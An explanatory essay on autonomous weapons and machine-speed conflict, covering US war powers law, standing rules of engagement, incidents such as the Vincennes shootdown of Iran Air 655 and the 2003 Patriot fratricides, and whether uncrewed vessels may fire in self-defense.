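# Autonomous weapons, machine-speed conflict and the delegation of decisions to use force

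## How a decision to use force is normally made, and what automation changes

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Most debate about these weapons is about whether they can tell soldiers from civilians in a war already under way, and who is responsible for their mistakes. But fighting between two states could also begin, or a small clash could spread, without any president, cabinet or legislature choosing to fight, because some weapons and defensive systems can open fire under instructions that people wrote weeks or years before.

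Laws on war-making mostly assume that an official decides whether to use force. The United States has the best-documented laws and weapons programs, and its arrangements show how much depends on that assumption.

### Who may start a war

The US Constitution divides war powers between Congress, which can declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the forces, and the president, who is commander in chief. An early draft of 1787 would have let Congress "make" war. On August 17, James Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved to replace "make" with "declare" to leave the executive the power to repel sudden attacks, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 56*. Roger Sherman preferred "make", but the Convention adopted the change. Justia's commentary on the clause, *Declaration of War*, says the new word could reduce Congress's role to formally recognizing a war that already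 exists, but that the delegates more likely wanted a president who could respond to an attack without waiting for a vote.

Scholars still disagree about how much this left to the president. Raoul Berger (1972) argued that the Framers gave the president only the power to repel sudden attacks, while Philip Bobbitt (1994) argued that a declaration cannot be a precondition of war because declarations follow wars that have already begun (both are listed in Georgetown Law's bibliography *Related Citations*). In practice, every major US war of the last sixty years rested on an authorization from Congress, according to *Delegating War Powers* (2024). The article therefore treats Congress's ability to delegate its power as the live constitutional question.

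The sudden-attack exception matters most for automation because governments tend to justify fast-reacting machines as defenses. The exception covers emergencies in which a president has no time to ask Congress. To cover these machines, it would also have to apply when a ship's crew has no time to ask the president, or when the ship has no crew.

### The War Powers Resolution

After Vietnam, Congress tried to define the president's share of the power to use force by passing the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over President Nixon's veto. It has not amended the resolution since. The resolution allows the president to send forces into hostilities only under a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. It does not limit where the armed forces must be when attacked, so an attack on a single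 warship far from home could qualify.

The Resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before introducing forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. Within 48 hours of introducing them, the president must send the leaders of both chambers a written report on the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration, and must report again at least every six months. The president must end the use of force within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorizes the fighting, extends the deadline, or is physically unable to meet because of an attack. The president may take up to 30 more days if the safe withdrawal of troops requires them. The 60 days run from the day the president files the first report or should have filed it, whichever comes first, so withholding the report does not delay the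 deadline.

The War Powers Resolution never defines "hostilities." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), the House report of the time took the word to include a confrontation in which no one has fired, provided there is a clear and present danger of armed conflict. The Service also points out that the Resolution lists only three permitted grounds and says it grants the president no new authority, which is hard to reconcile with some readers' view that a president may fight for any reason during the 60 days. Another clause forbids inferring authority for hostilities from a spending law that does not expressly grant it, so funding an automated defense does not by itself authorize a war that the defense might start.

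The president's only duty to Congress before force is used is an initial consultation, and the wording of that requirement excuses the president when there is no time. A system that fires within seconds leaves no time to consult before it fires. The president could still consult when officials switch the system on, but the text does not clearly require that unless hostilities are already close.

### From the president to the weapon

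Once a president decides to use force, the order follows a route Congress set by statute. It goes from the president to the secretary of defense, then to a combatant commander, a four-star officer in charge of a region or a broad mission. The president may change this route because the statute begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President," as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer: The Department of Defense*. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can pass orders along but has no command authority. Each service's component commands are below the combatant commander. For example, US Naval Forces Central Command answers to US Central Command, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer: Control and Command of the U.S. Military* (2026) explains. The order then goes down to the ship, squadron or battery whose crew fires the weapon.

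Each link in the chain of command is a person who can ask whether the order still makes sense. Involving these people slows the decision but also provides a safeguard, though nobody designed the chain mainly for that purpose.

The place of uncrewed forces in this chain is unsettled. Pentagon leaders have set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

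### Degrees of human control

Specialists describe a person's role in a weapon's firing in terms of a "loop." With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. This includes a guided missile that homes by itself on a target its operator picked. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene. These categories depend on the operator's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer: U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) draws this point from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

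The Pentagon also counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Its definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes systems that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. This is sensible because a supervisor can stop a weapon only if there is time to act, and an engagement that ends in a few seconds may not leave enough. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writers routinely conflate the categories. The official definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

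A preprogrammed response is an action that a system takes automatically when its sensors detect conditions set in advance. A persistent autonomous system is an uncrewed system that is left in place for days or longer and can act when its conditions are met. Neither needs artificial intelligence. A naval mine, for example, is laid and left unattended until a passing ship sets it off. Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines or autonomous cyber tools.

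### Three uses of machines

Militaries can bring machines into decisions about force in three ways, and arguments about one often go astray when people apply them to another.

Machines can sift intelligence, estimate what an adversary will do next, or recommend a course of action, while a person decides whether to fight. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) cites reports that contractors working with US special forces have already tested such tools for predicting attacks. The danger is that people tend to accept a computer's output, a habit psychologists call automation bias, so a leader may endorse a forecast that nobody has examined.

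A machine can also pick targets in a war that is already under way. Erskine and Miller show that nearly all diplomacy on military AI has dealt with this use. The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons and the US-led political declaration of 2023 both concern weapons and the law on the conduct of war. Diplomats have rarely discussed rules for AI in decisions to start a war. The exception is nuclear weapons, whose use the United States, Britain and France have pledged to keep under human control. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024.

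In the third use, the machine's own action starts hostilities. Erskine and Miller call this automated self-defense, and their examples are autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate unintentionally, and automatic replies to cyberattacks. They admit that their wider forecast, of AI moving into decisions to go to war, remains speculative. This third use is the only one in which a state could find itself at war without any official having decided on the event that began it.

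The same weapon can choose a target within a war or start a conflict, and its hardware alone does not show which it is doing. If a ship's automatic defenses destroy an approaching aircraft during a declared war, that is a choice of target. In peacetime, the same software responding to the same radar track may fire the first shot of a conflict. The difference is the political situation, which the weapon may have no means of sensing.

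### A decision made earlier, and in general terms

In the third case, people still shape the decision to use force. They build the system, write the conditions under which it fires, and order it into place. Pentagon policy already lets people exercise judgment through such acts. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that this does not imply a human in the loop. A person can meet the requirement by assessing the environment and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

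Suppose a navy stations armed uncrewed boats across a strait, with instructions to sink any foreign warship that crosses a certain line at night without identifying itself. A minister approves the rule in March, with an invasion fleet in mind. One night in October, during a week of peace talks, a lone frigate with a broken radio drifts over the line, and the boats sink it. The minister did make a decision to use force, but it covered a class of events, and the minister made it without knowing about the frigate, the radio or the talks. Under the ordinary procedure, someone would have had to look at this particular ship that night and decide whether to sink it.

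The best-known legal analysis of this problem is *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024) by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. States may come to think they need autonomous systems to counter hypersonic missiles and other threats too fast for people to respond to, in a kind of conflict known as "hyperwar." Deeks argues that using autonomy to initiate force may then amount to delegating the decision to go to war. Any state that wants such systems should therefore ask whether its own law lets a leader delegate that decision.

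Presidents have long delegated decisions to use force to other people. Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without asking first. In UVA Law's interview *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks names three risks of such delegation: it can weaken civilian command, the delegate may act in a way the president did not intend, and outsiders may be unable to tell who made the decision. Deeks then imagines delegating such decisions to a machine. A nuclear command system might determine on its own when to launch against an attack that looks imminent, or a cyber defense system might respond to an intrusion by activating implants already hidden in the attacker's systems to cause physical damage. The cyber example is more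 realistic, given the pledges on nuclear control.

Whether a rule approved in advance delegates the decision to use force depends on how much it leaves open. The minister who approved the rule for the strait arguably delegated nothing and decided conditionally, as a person who sets a trap does. A narrow rule such as "Sink any warship that crosses this line" does look like an early decision, because the boats have little to judge beyond what counts as a warship. "Sink any warship that is about to attack" looks more like a delegation. It leaves them nearly everything to judge, and an officer given that order would clearly be exercising delegated power. The drawback of the narrow rule is that it would make the boats fire on the frigate with the broken radio. Whether Congress or a president may lawfully adopt either kind of rule is a separate question.

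### The Australian National University project

The largest body of work on the role of machines in decisions to go to war comes from a project that Toni Erskine of the Australian National University led from 2022 to 2025, funded by Australia's Department of Defence. Scholars from several disciplines met at workshops in June 2023 and July 2024 and tried out their recommendations on senior Australian officials. The resulting policy report, Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), groups its findings under four "complications." Machines may displace human judgment, which would affect deterrence and escalation. People may defer to machines. The opacity of these systems may damage the legitimacy of a decision to fight, at home and abroad. The systems may also reshape institutions and chains of command, for better or worse.

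The contributors disagree about what to do about automated self-defense. Deeks assumes that states may adopt it and proposes conditions. Such a system could err, Deeks warns, because of poor training, data poisoned by another state, or an unforeseen interaction with another automated system. Deeks recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions on whether anyone may delegate force to a machine, and by what standards. Deeks also recommends that states hesitate to field systems that are no more accurate than people, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily. The sociologist Jenny Davis would prohibit automating any decision to resort to force. She would keep experienced officers and intelligence specialists at the center of these decisions, because technicians who understand only the software would not be enough.

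Both proposals are hard to apply in some cases. A ban has to specify what counts as a decision to resort to force, and it is unclear whether a ship's defenses firing on an incoming missile in peacetime would qualify. An accuracy standard needs a record to measure against, but the incidents that matter, false alarms capable of starting a war, are rare. Much of the project's work is also argument rather than measurement, and many of the briefs concern advice to leaders. Paul Lushenko's survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges did gather new data. It found that they generally trust AI, and that human oversight, precision and non-lethal use affect how much they trust it. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how an automated defense would behave in a crisis.

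### Four questions

If the human decision has moved to an earlier moment, it helps to identify where in the process it was made. Four questions are mostly enough to establish this, and they apply equally to a standing order, a missile defense and a field of waiting drones.

The rule might come from a legislature, a president, a fleet commander or a contractor's engineer choosing a threshold in software. In the strait case, a minister approved the wording, but someone else had to decide which readings from the boats' sensors would count as a warship.

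The trigger for using force may be a physical fact, such as an object approaching above a certain speed, or a judgment about another side's intentions. An adversary might be able to fake the trigger, or a third party might set it off by accident.

The power to stop a system can belong both to a supervisor who has seconds to intervene and to an official who could recall the boats when peace talks begin. The official's power is easy to forget, and it may be the only way to stop a persistent system.

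The War Powers Resolution gives a president 48 hours to report a use of force to Congress, but the president must first know what happened. If a machine acted while out of contact with its operators, the government that owns it may first hear of the engagement from the other side.

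## Standing rules of engagement and the self-defense authority of local commanders

The captain of an American warship may open fire in self-defense without a new order. That authority comes from standing rules of engagement, the permanent orders that set out when US forces may use force, including in peacetime. As with the minister's rule for the strait, senior officials decide in advance which circumstances justify force, but under the standing rules a person on the spot still decides whether those circumstances have arisen.

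The latest published version of the standing rules of engagement is instruction 3121.01B of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dated June 2005. Parts of it remain secret. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted text in response to a freedom-of-information request, and Army lawyers explain the public parts in *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of their operational law handbook. The secretary of defense approves the rules, which cover all operations outside US territory, as well as the air and sea defense of the United States.

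### Who may fire, and on what grounds

The rules divide self-defense into four types, according to who is being defended. Unit self-defense is a commander's authority and duty to defend the unit and other US forces nearby. Each service member may also act in individual self-defense, though a unit commander may limit this. National self-defense covers the country, its forces and, in certain circumstances, its citizens, their property and US commercial assets. Unit commanders may exercise it too, on terms set out in a classified appendix. Collective self-defense protects foreign forces or foreign civilians whom the United States has designated, and only the president or the secretary of defense may authorize it.

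A commander may fire in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or designated persons or property. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent hostile act. The definitions also cover force, or the threat of force, that would impede US forces in their mission. A foreign navy that threatened force to stop a US survey ship from working would therefore show hostile intent, even if it did not want to hurt the crew. Forces at any level may use the facts they know at the time to judge whether an attack is imminent, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

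Senior officials can also declare a whole force hostile. US units may then engage its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. The Army lawyers describe this as a shift from conduct to status, since the decision to engage now depends on who the other side are rather than what they are doing. It would also make automation much easier, because software can recognize a type of warship more easily than it can work out what the captain intends.

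Commanders adjust the rules through "supplemental measures." Some of these permit a weapon or tactic that needs approval from the secretary of defense or a combatant commander, and the rest tighten the rules. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted without asking first. A commander at any level may add restrictions but must notify the secretary when tightening rules the secretary approved. No supplemental measure can take away unit self-defense.

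### From a radar contact to a shot

Suppose that in peacetime a US destroyer in international waters detects an unknown aircraft flying toward it. The crew tries to identify it by radio, by comparing its track with filed flight plans, and by electronic interrogation, in which the ship sends a coded signal and the aircraft's transponder answers. If a fighter is available, its pilot may fly out to inspect the aircraft. The Department of Defense text lists reasons for doubt that anyone facing an unknown aircraft should consider: it may be a civilian flight, its crew may be lost, in distress or defecting, a hijacker may be in control, or nobody may be aboard.

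The captain then has to judge intent. If time permits, the crew warns the aircraft, which gives it a chance to turn away and gives the captain evidence of its intent. *Rules of Engagement* makes the same point about road checkpoints, where soldiers use signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots partly because a driver's reaction helps reveal the driver's intent.

If the aircraft keeps coming and the captain concludes that an attack is imminent, the captain may fire without approval from Washington. The force may exceed the threat in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope may not exceed what is needed to respond decisively. The ship may also pursue an attacker that continues to behave in a hostile way, again without Washington's approval.

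The captain's judgment can have legal consequences well beyond the ship because the captain's report is usually the first evidence of an attack on the armed forces. Such an attack is one of the War Powers Resolution's three grounds for entering hostilities. Opposing captains also act under their own rules, and US actions could lead them to respond in self-defense. Army lawyers recognize this risk and state that one purpose of the US rules is to keep US actions from "forcing a potential opponent into a 'self-defense' response."

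### The Persian Gulf, 1987–88

During the Iran–Iraq war, the US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers sailing under the American flag. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired back. The Navy faulted its captain for failing to defend it, which showed other captains in the Gulf that they could be blamed for not defending their ships.

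Over the next year US forces captured an Iranian minelayer, sank patrol boats and destroyed oil platforms. In April 1988, after an Iranian mine nearly sank the USS Samuel B. Roberts, President Reagan ordered a day of attacks that destroyed or crippled several of Iran's main warships. These larger operations grew out of incidents at sea, but local commanders did not make the decision to launch them. Reagan wrote to Congress after the main clashes, citing self-defense under the UN Charter and his authority as commander in chief. He described the letters as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution but did not concede that its 60-day limit applied. Members of Congress sued to have the limit applied, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

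On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's sensor data on the aircraft was roughly accurate. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first announced that the aircraft had been descending toward the ship at 7,500 feet and 520 miles per hour. According to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, data from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, reportedly showed it climbing at 12,000 feet and about 400 miles per hour. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation attributed the misreadings to stress in a crew that had seen its first combat that morning.

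The Aegis computer system contributed to the confusion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, it had matched the airliner to a track number from another ship, USS Sides, and given the airliner's original number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, the answer was "descending, speed 450 knots," which was true of the Navy jet. That speed is about 520 miles per hour, so the Pentagon's first public account seems to have used the wrong aircraft's speed.

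Commander David Carlson, aboard the Sides, had watched the contact climb without any of an F-14's electronic emissions and concluded that it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Meanwhile, the crew of the Vincennes broadcast several warnings, and the lack of a reply looked to them like hostile intent.

Crowe later said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" needed to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. That comes close to reversing the burden of proof. The written rules require a demonstration of hostile intent, but under pressure an approaching aircraft had to demonstrate that it had none, and its pilots did not know they had to do so.

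Reagan reported the incident to Congress the next day and again justified it as self-defense. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the United States apologized and offered to compensate the families, and the investigators rejected Iran's accusation that the United States had shot the plane down deliberately. The memorandum approving the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) also withdrew an administrative censure that a regional commander had issued.

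### The Red Sea from 2023

In October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney began shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthis, the movement controlling much of Yemen, had launched over the Red Sea. Other ships soon did the same. That December the USS Mason destroyed an attack drone flying toward it, at least its second that month. The Navy described this as self-defense, though officials were not sure that the ship was the target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*). I think most captains would have fired despite that uncertainty.

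In January 2024 US and British forces bombed Houthi sites in Yemen. President Biden reported the strikes to Congress on January 12, citing his powers as commander in chief and self-defense. He had apparently not reported the earlier shootdowns separately. Members of Congress from both parties objected that a continuing campaign needed their approval, but neither Biden nor President Trump, who ordered a much larger bombing campaign in March 2025, obtained it.

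Each shootdown was easy to justify on its own, since a captain with a drone approaching had little choice. But the president had chosen to keep ships where the Houthis would shoot at them, and the resulting attacks became grounds for striking Yemen. An official who places forces where they are likely to be attacked has made part of the decision to fight before any captain sees a radar contact.

### Defending partners in Syria and Somalia

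Collective self-defense extends local commanders' authority to the defense of people who are not American. In June 2017 a US Navy fighter shot down a Syrian government aircraft that had bombed near Kurdish-led forces allied with the United States. Congress had never authorized war with Syria, but in August the State Department told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the 2001 authorization to use force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks also covered defending partners fighting the Islamic State.

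In July 2021, US Africa Command struck al-Shabaab militants in Somalia who were attacking Somali commandos. No American troops were with the commandos. The Biden administration had required White House approval for most strikes outside recognized war zones, but the Pentagon said the command already had authority to defend its partners. Presidents have reported operations in Somalia in their periodic war powers letters and justified them mainly under the same 2001 law, treating al-Shabaab as an associate of al-Qaeda.

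This arrangement comes closer to a preprogrammed response than any other human one. An official in Washington designates a partner, perhaps months before an attack, and from then on the partner's enemies can trigger an American military response by attacking it. The commander can still decline if the partner started the fight, or if the attacker belongs to a government that Washington does not want to provoke.

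### Can software recognize hostile intent?

A programmer could write a test that tells a weapon to fire if an object is heading toward the ship above a set speed, is emitting a targeting radar signal, and has ignored two warnings. Each of these conditions is measurable. The released rules also contain indicators of hostile intent, although censors have removed most of them. One surviving fragment concerns when missile-capable aircraft "may display hostile intent," but it is cut off before the conditions are listed.

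According to the same document, "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent," and commanders must use their best judgment, drawing on intelligence, political and military factors, and technological capabilities. The section on space operations likewise states that its chart of indicators should not be treated as a checklist. A fixed test would therefore replace the judgment that the rules require, even if every item came from the military's own indicators.

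Flight 655 does not fully support either side of this argument. Software acting directly on the Aegis track would not have misheard a track number or wrongly concluded that the airliner was descending. If it had required a fighter's radar emissions before firing, it would not have fired. But if it had relied on heading and unanswered warnings, it would have killed the same 290 people, because the airliner was flying toward the ship and did not reply. Better sensing would have corrected the crew's factual errors, but someone would still have had to decide beforehand how much weight to give a failure to answer warnings.

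A stricter test solves only part of the problem because it lets more attackers through. An aircraft can approach with its radar off and fire using information from another source. If a navy loosens the test to catch that aircraft, it again risks shooting down an airliner like the one that was lost. A captain faces the same tradeoff but can adapt to circumstances, giving an unidentified plane more room during peace talks than after a missile attack. Software could have a setting for this, but somebody would have to remember to change it. An adversary could also probe a fixed test to learn how close it could come, or provoke a shot it wanted to publicize.

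Hostile acts are easier to encode than hostile intent. A missile already flying at a ship has no crew and no innocent explanation, which is one reason navies have accepted automatic firing modes for last-ditch defense. The strong case for letting a machine respond to a missile in flight lends little support to letting one infer what the people in an approaching aircraft or boat intend, and I would put the main dividing line between the two.

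Uncrewed boats make that inference even harder. On June 15, 2026, a Chinese destroyer northwest of the Philippines met a Lightfish, a 12-foot uncrewed boat belonging to the California company Seasats. The boat followed the warship on radar from about ten nautical miles and came within several hundred meters. It was unarmed, but small drone boats had already sunk or damaged Russian warships in the Black Sea. Altman and Rogoway (2026) report in *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* that the destroyer changed course and did not fire. They note that a flag or an identification signal would have proved little, since anyone can fake either. A warning might not have helped much, because silence from a boat with no one aboard is an even weaker sign of intent than silence was in 1988.

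### Does an uncrewed vessel have a right of self-defense?

The question is now a practical one. In July 2026, US Central Command sent three uncrewed Corsair boats against an Iranian submarine and ship maintenance facility, the first US combat strike by uncrewed boats (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). By late October, a medium-sized uncrewed US Navy vessel was on its first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*).

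One answer is that an uncrewed warship is part of the armed forces and its side may defend it like any other. Lucianna Stamper, a Navy lawyer, makes the fullest case for this in *Life, Liberty, and Property* (2021), published in the *Naval Law Review*. Government vessels and aircraft have sovereign immunity whether or not anyone is aboard, so other states may not search or seize them. States have also long claimed a right to defend their ships on the high seas, and Stamper sees no reason for that right to depend on having a crew. If it did, an adversary could blind a fleet by destroying its uncrewed sensors one by one, without ever giving their owner grounds to respond.

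The US government has taken this position at least once. In June 2019, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft worth about $176 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it was in Iranian airspace. When the United States justified killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani to the UN Security Council in January 2020, it listed the shootdown among a series of "armed attacks," the term in the UN Charter for what triggers the right of self-defense.

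The opposing answer is that the craft is property, and its owner's right to protect it does not extend to killing. States have often cited destroyed property when reporting self-defense to the Security Council, but according to Stamper's reading of a Harvard Law School collection, every such letter from 1945 to 2018 also involved a breach of territory or a danger to life. Legal scholars mostly doubted that the loss of the Global Hawk alone could justify military strikes. Under Army training guidance, *Rules of Engagement* explains, soldiers in most operations short of war may not use deadly force to protect property that is not essential to the mission. They may use lesser force against a thief stealing rations, but may shoot only if the thief threatens someone's life.

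American behavior has been closer to the second answer. President Trump called off strikes on Iran after the Global Hawk was lost and said that the absence of a pilot had made "a big, big difference." In a wargame that Stamper describes, every team of US military personnel approved strikes on the attacking state when it shot down a crewed aircraft, and no team did when the aircraft was uncrewed. When China seized a US underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, Washington protested and got it back within days. Under the standing rules, US forces follow a similar course when foreign forces have already taken government property. They tell the foreign forces whose it is, ask for its return, and request guidance from higher authority. But force used to disrupt the recovery of property vital to national security is a hostile act under the rules, so a dispute over an uncrewed boat could still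 turn into a fight between crewed ships.

Stamper takes a position between the two, arguing that destroying an uncrewed craft could sometimes amount to an armed attack, depending on how closely the craft was tied to the state, why the attacker chose it and how much damage resulted. Stamper recommends a non-binding international agreement to settle expectations before the next incident. This seems a reasonable account of when a government may respond, but it does not establish that the craft itself may open fire. A boat has no rights or duties of its own. Under the US rules, the duty of unit self-defense rests with a commander, who could be ashore, watching through the boat's cameras. If the link fails and the boat fires on its own, it is following an instruction someone wrote earlier, and no commander has found hostile intent in that case.

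### Does the case for standing rules carry over?

The best argument for standing rules is that without them, crews would sometimes die waiting for permission to fire. A sea-skimming missile may leave a ship with a minute or less to respond, and no president could make these decisions one by one. In 1987, the crew of the USS Stark did not fire at two incoming Iraqi missiles, and 37 sailors were killed.

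Self-defense is much less urgent when a vessel has no crew. If an uncrewed boat alone at sea sinks while waiting for permission to fire, the loss could be expensive, and it could expose secret equipment if the attacker captures the wreck, but a government can respond the next day, after finding out what happened. Deterrence doesn't require the boat to shoot back. Altman and Rogoway observe that states already fire on drones during periods of tension in which they would not fire on crewed aircraft. An owner who wants to discourage this can announce that it will respond to such attacks, and then have an official decide how.

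The argument is stronger when people are nearby. Unit self-defense extends to other US forces in the vicinity, so an uncrewed boat stationed ahead of a destroyer may be protecting several hundred sailors. If it detects a missile flying toward them, waiting could be as deadly as it was for the Stark. Protecting those sailors is then the justification for letting the boat fire, and this justification weakens as the boat moves away from them.

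A navy could turn this into a rule that an uncrewed craft may destroy missiles and drones to protect itself, but may fire on anything carrying people only to protect other people and only with a commander's approval. A crewed ship could then board or capture the craft, which would be a real loss but usually a recoverable one. The harder problem is that the craft would have to tell whether an approaching object had anyone aboard. The current rules list that question among the doubts to resolve before firing on an airborne object. The crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter despite having one of the most advanced radars afloat.

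## Defensive systems programmed to fire within seconds

Several weapons in service today can fire on an incoming missile without a person approving the shot. At least 30 countries have supervised defensive weapons of this kind, according to Scharre (2018), a former Pentagon official who helped shape US policy on autonomous weapons. The case for automatic fire is strongest against a missile in flight. But a radar detects only an object, which software or a person must then classify as a missile, and the worst accidents with these defenses began with a wrong classification.

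### From sensor to interceptor

Automatic defenses follow roughly the same steps. A radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and software joins the measurements into a track. The software compares the track's speed, height and heading with stored criteria for a threat, and may check whether the object answers a coded signal that friendly aircraft recognize. If the track meets the criteria, the software assigns a weapon and calculates where the target will be when the shot arrives. Depending on the mode, the system then fires or waits for a person's command.

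Phalanx, a radar-guided rotary gun on a ship's deck, is the last protection against missiles that have passed the ship's other defenses. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can carry out the whole sequence alone, from searching for a target to checking that it is destroyed. According to *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a training text, crews can run the gun in automatic or manual mode, and it has one control panel nearby and another elsewhere. The main human decision in automatic mode is to switch that mode on. The crew can switch it off, but probably not once a missile is within the gun's short range. Horowitz (2016) noted that many of the close-in guns used by the United States and more than two dozen other militaries have an automatic mode.

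Aegis, which the Vincennes carried and other US cruisers and destroyers still use, controls missiles with a much longer reach. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. Officers enter stored instructions called "doctrine," which *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ship manuals, describes as the means by which people adjust and select a combat system's automated reactions. An instruction might cover anything that enters a certain zone above a certain speed without identifying itself. In some Aegis modes, the system prepares an engagement and a person orders the launch. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the system launches at any track that fits the doctrine unless someone intervenes.

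The US Army's ground-based Patriot system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s missile defense that the Army designed for the opening minutes of a nuclear war. He thought the mode suited Safeguard because everything coming toward it at the edge of space would probably be a warhead. Patriot watches lower airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for them to manage each step by hand.

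Before a Patriot battery fires, people choose its mode, its criteria for each type of threat, which identification codes it carries and whether its launchers are on standby or ready. Mistakes in several of these settings contributed to the deaths of three airmen in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification system and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing the pilot and navigator.

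The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes Britain's inquiry, which found that the computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles in use worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and a descending jet fitted them. The aircraft's identification system had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The battery's crew had no direct link to the headquarters that could have given them a wider picture.

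If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the self-defense rules of engagement. Under the standing rules, a commander determines whether a hostile act has occurred, but here the commander's evidence was a symbol that software had put on a screen.

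After this accident, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

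The second accident is more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep a person in charge of a fast system. The commanders had deliberately added a human step, but it failed because the officer who took it did not know, or had forgotten, that it amounted to an order to fire.

Patriot also did its main job, stopping at least eight of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it fired at, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, more than 4,000 for every missile. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to only about one in 20,000 missions, but they made up two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counted. When real threats are rare, even a small error rate can produce a large share of wrong shots. That share would be larger still in peacetime, when nearly every radar track is harmless.

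The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were poorly suited to this war, and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and a general who asked for help after the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice. The Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley reported that similar errors continued in later tests.

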